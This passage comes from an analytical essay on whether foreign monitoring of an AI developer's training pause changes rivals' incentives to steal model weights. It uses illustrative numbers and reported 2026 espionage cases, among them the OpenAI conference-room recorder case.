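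Most of the added incentive to steal the weights comes from the pause itself, because a rival that already thinks the pause is probably real will expect them to stay valuable for longer. Monitoring only removes the remaining doubt. The effect is weaker if only one company pauses, since its competitors will keep improving their models and the stolen model will still fall behind. It would be strongest in the industry-wide halt that some politicians want.

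Permitted access may also make a break-in easier. Inspectors and evaluators could leak secrets, and any device attached to the developer's chips is one more machine for hackers to attack. If these weaknesses lower the value needed to justify a break-in from 7 to 5.5, a break-in worth 6 becomes worthwhile.

Information that outsiders obtain legally can also make stolen material more useful. In August 1945, days after the atomic bombings of Japan, the US government published the Smyth Report, which described how it had made the bombs but left out the most sensitive details. Soviet scientists used the report as a guide to which methods were worth trying, and material from their spies, including the design of the plutonium bomb, filled in some of the gaps. The spying had begun well before the report came out, so publication did not prompt the theft. But a rival that had read an inspector's account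 of an AI laboratory would similarly know better what to look for.

On the other hand, access gives the rival something to lose, since the developer can send the monitors home if the host state catches it stealing. Suppose the rival values the monitoring at 3, the share of the information it supplies, and has a 40% chance of being caught if it tries to steal the weights. The risk of losing the monitoring then adds 1.2 to the expected cost of a break-in, raising it from 5.5 back to 6.7, which is more than the break-in is worth. This risk deters theft only if the host state can tell who did it and is willing to end the arrangement. A government that badly wanted the deal to survive might overlook the theft.

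If the weights stay valuable for longer and theft gets easier, the rival gains 2 by breaking in, the same as without monitoring. The developer would then have let monitors in and given up some secrets without making its weights any safer. If either effect were slightly larger, monitoring would leave the weights less safe than no monitoring.

### Revealing the model as well as the pause

Monitoring may also reveal how good a withheld model is. Suppose the rival knows that such a model exists and thinks it is equally likely to be worth 2 or 8. If monitoring confirms only the pause, the rival stays out because the average value of 5 is too low to justify a break-in. If monitoring also reveals the model's quality, the rival will break in only if the model is worth 8. The developer would then lose the more valuable, and perhaps more dangerous, model.

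The comparison is less one-sided if the rival would otherwise assume the worst. A government that knows nothing about a secret model may prudently assume it is powerful. If the government believed it was worth 8, it would break in to steal the model even if monitoring had confirmed the pause. Evidence that the model was ordinary could then reassure the government. In August, OpenAI revealed a good deal about Astra's possible abilities without letting in a foreign monitor, so a rival did not need one to know that the model might be worth stealing.

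A developer can try to show that it has paused by disclosing its activity while keeping its results secret. For example, an evaluator could report that no large training run had taken place without publishing test scores for the withheld model. This is harder when the pause covers internal use of a model. To confirm that nobody is using the model, a monitor has to know that it exists and where it is kept, and a thief needs the same information.

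### Less need for a hedge

A government that suspects a pause is false may want to steal the model partly as insurance, so that it is not left helpless when the developer reveals what it has been building. A believable pause weakens this motive. Suppose the model was originally worth 5 to the government, including 2 for insurance, and monitoring halves the insurance value. Even if the pause adds 1.5 by keeping the model at the frontier, the total is 5.5, which is still less than the cost of theft, so the government does not steal it. But if the access given for monitoring has also cut that cost to 5.5, the reassurance is not enough to prevent theft.

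A rival's incentive to steal model weights depends on whether it expects training to resume. A government that was sure in September that OpenAI had stopped training could still have wanted a copy of the company's best model for when training restarted. Advance notice of restarts would therefore probably reduce that incentive more than further evidence that training had stopped.

A state that expects cyberattacks that use a withheld model may also want the weights to study those attacks and prepare its defences. Monitoring might persuade the state that the developer is keeping the model out of use, but the state would have to trust that this will continue.

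### Why a defender cannot tell who is only checking

If OpenAI's security staff found a foreign hacker in their network, they would not know whether he was there to check the pause or to steal the weights. A spy who wants to see a list of training jobs and one who wants the weights both need a working account, a map of the network and a way to stay unnoticed. The staff may be able to tell them apart only when the hacker starts to copy a very large file, and by then it may be too late to stop him. He may also have orders to check the pause now and steal the weights later if the pause turns out to be false.

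Suppose nine in ten such intruders only want to check. Letting them stay is worth the risk only if the benefit of reassuring a rival is more than a ninth of the loss from a theft. A security team would be unlikely to accept that risk, because the company would suffer the theft while much of the benefit would go to the two governments. The rival cannot easily reassure the team either, because it has no way to prove that it looked only at the job list.

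Permitted monitoring can somewhat improve the host state's position. If six of ten intruders want to check the pause and four want to steal weights, monitoring that satisfies five of the six leaves five intruders, four of whom are thieves. The host state can then respond to intrusions more harshly, with less fear of punishing a government that only wanted reassurance, and this makes theft riskier. A government with an approved way to check would also find it harder to excuse a break-in as an attempt to verify the pause.

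Spies can adjust their behaviour to what the defender is likely to notice. *Spies in a barrel* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Theoretical Politics*, presents a formal model of counterintelligence in which a state can learn about foreign agents' activities from their earlier choices, and the agents can moderate what they do. Where spies can hold back in this way, quiet behaviour is weak evidence of harmless intentions. An intruder who has read only job lists for months may be checking that the pause is real, or may be waiting for a model worth the risk of stealing.

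Permitted monitoring could give a spy more reason to steal model weights by making his continued access less valuable. Suppose a spy already inside the developer's network learns things about the pause that are worth 0.5 units a month to his government, with a 5% risk of discovery each month. If he stays quiet, his access is worth about 10 units in total (0.5 divided by 0.05). Copying the weights would gain 5 units but expose him at once, so he leaves them alone. If monitoring then supplies three-quarters of the same information, staying quiet is worth only 2.5 units, and he does better to copy the weights and leave.

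The numbers are again invented, and a real spy could have other reasons to stay, such as collecting research ideas or waiting for a better model, though a real pause would make the wait longer. Still, a developer should look for intruders already in its network before it admits monitors.

### Motives in the reported spying of 2026

How well permitted monitoring would protect model weights depends mostly on whether spies want information about a developer or the technology itself. The public evidence from 2026 mostly concerns spies seeking technology, though some of it comes from people with reasons to emphasize theft.

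On 21 July the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on threats to the United States 25 years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The hearing was part of a review of the recommendations made after those attacks, according to the committee's *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026). The chairman, Rick Crawford, named AI as one of many new concerns and said China and Russia had exploited weaknesses in American counterintelligence. His opening statement did not mention spying on AI laboratories.

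Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, told Congress that anyone at China's Ministry of State Security today would be "looking at frontier model companies", according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Another witness, H. R. McMaster, a national security adviser in President Trump's first term, said that counterterrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place people in American firms. According to Defense One, the danger is that rivals could close a technological gap without the cost and time of doing the research themselves.

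The report of the hearing includes nothing about checking OpenAI's August and September pauses, but the hearing took place before them. The witnesses were former officials who wanted more money and attention for counterintelligence, so their testimony is better evidence of what American security experts fear than of what Chinese agencies have been told to collect.

In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that AI companies based in China were using distillation against American frontier models, capturing their outputs to train other models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). These companies have an obvious commercial reason to want better models and much less reason than a government to care whether a pause is real.

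A company can distil a model by asking it questions, without breaking into anything, but only if the developer has released it. A pause in releases could therefore make a new model's weights more valuable to a foreign company, because it could not use distillation to copy the model's abilities instead. Few companies could break into a well-defended laboratory on their own, but some might get help from their government.

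The firmest evidence of motive is a criminal conviction. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that in January a US court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. The documents might help a rival build its own models, but the case had nothing to do with a pause. Mint also quotes Amy Kremer, who leads the campaign group Humans First, as saying that a spy can get something useful without stealing a model, because he can "just find out what they're working on". That is close to the motive for checking a pause, but Kremer was giving a warning and did not cite an actual case.

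The closest thing to evidence of that motive is a hacking campaign that the security company Proofpoint reported in October. The hackers posed as American AI experts, including the former White House official Lynne Parker, in emails meant to steal the recipients' passwords. The targets included people who work on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategies. According to NDTV Profit's *Chinese Hackers Posed As US AI Experts To Target Policy Researchers*, Proofpoint thinks the hackers are Chinese and concluded that they were interested in US policymaking as well as technology.

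Proofpoint based its attribution on the hackers' malware, internet infrastructure and choice of targets. Beijing consistently denies conducting cyber-espionage. The campaign reached fewer than ten people, and the two messages Parker knew of went out in early July, before the August and September pauses. The campaign suggests that someone, probably in China, wanted to know what Americans were planning to do about AI. A government with that interest would presumably want to know whether a pause was real, but the hackers targeted policy experts, not a laboratory's training records.

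### The recorder at OpenAI

The best-known case of the year is harder to interpret. On 30 September, OpenAI found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi citizen, on 9 October. The complaint accuses him of intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, but does not explain what he might have wanted to do with them, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. He has pleaded not guilty.

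Prosecutors at first left open the possibility of espionage. They wrote in October that the engineer might have wanted to improve his business prospects, help a foreign government or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. They also alleged that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia.

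UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* also reports an allegation that he had searched an internal tool for information about OpenAI's meetings with a Saudi ministry and with Humain, the Saudi state's AI company. If so, he may have been curious about OpenAI's business with his own country. Someone with that motive would have little use for the weights and might not care about a pause, so permitted monitoring would not affect him.

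By late November, it looked less likely that the Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI's headquarters was a spy. Prosecutors told the court they knew of nothing to show that he had spied, taken trade secrets or worked for another country. Judge Alex Tse agreed to release him on bail and said there was "no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

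At the same hearing, a prosecutor said that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI, and trade-secret material on his computer. His lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to "prove illusory". The trial is due to begin on 20 January, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

Whatever the court decides, a recorder in that room could have helped a spy with either motive. OpenAI used the room for meetings about technical research, product plans, business strategy and partnerships, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. The Justice Department says the recorder was placed there around 28 September, during OpenAI's 11-day pause. A listener might have heard executives discuss when to restart training or how their next model worked. Nobody has alleged that the recorder was connected with the pause, and it could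 not have copied model weights.

States sometimes recruit technology workers for information alone. In 2022, according to The Straits Times, a US court found a former Twitter employee guilty of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to identify their critics on the platform. No monitoring arrangement would have given the officials that information.

### Monitoring and better security together

Thefts of technology are more likely to become public than attempts to check a pause. American law punishes the theft of trade secrets, and prosecutors can use stolen files as evidence. A spy who only read a list of training jobs might leave no trace, and a developer that caught him might still report him as a suspected thief. The lack of public cases of checking is therefore weak evidence that it does not happen. The Google conviction and the distillation warning are better evidence that some people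 want the technology itself, which monitoring a pause will not give them.

Better security can stop some of these thieves on its own, and others when combined with monitoring. The rival that valued the model at 8 and the information at 4 broke in with or without monitoring when a break-in cost 7. If the developer raises that cost to 10, the rival still breaks in without monitoring, because the break-in is worth 12. With monitoring, the break-in is worth only 9, so the rival stays out.

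OpenAI's overhaul in September presumably made breaking in harder. AI can also help defenders. OpenAI says it used its own models to work out where the recorder came from and who planted it. But a company cannot punish a foreign state, so deterring theft also depends on the company's government. According to Defense One, the White House has told national security agencies to help protect advanced American AI, but it has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one for quantum research.

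Monitoring could also undo some of the new security. If the monitors' access lowered the cost of a break-in from 10 to 8.5, the rival that valued the model at 8 would break in again. A developer worried about theft of its weights should therefore prefer monitoring that gives a rival no new way in, such as advance notice of restarts and a weekly public statement from evaluators who already work inside the company.
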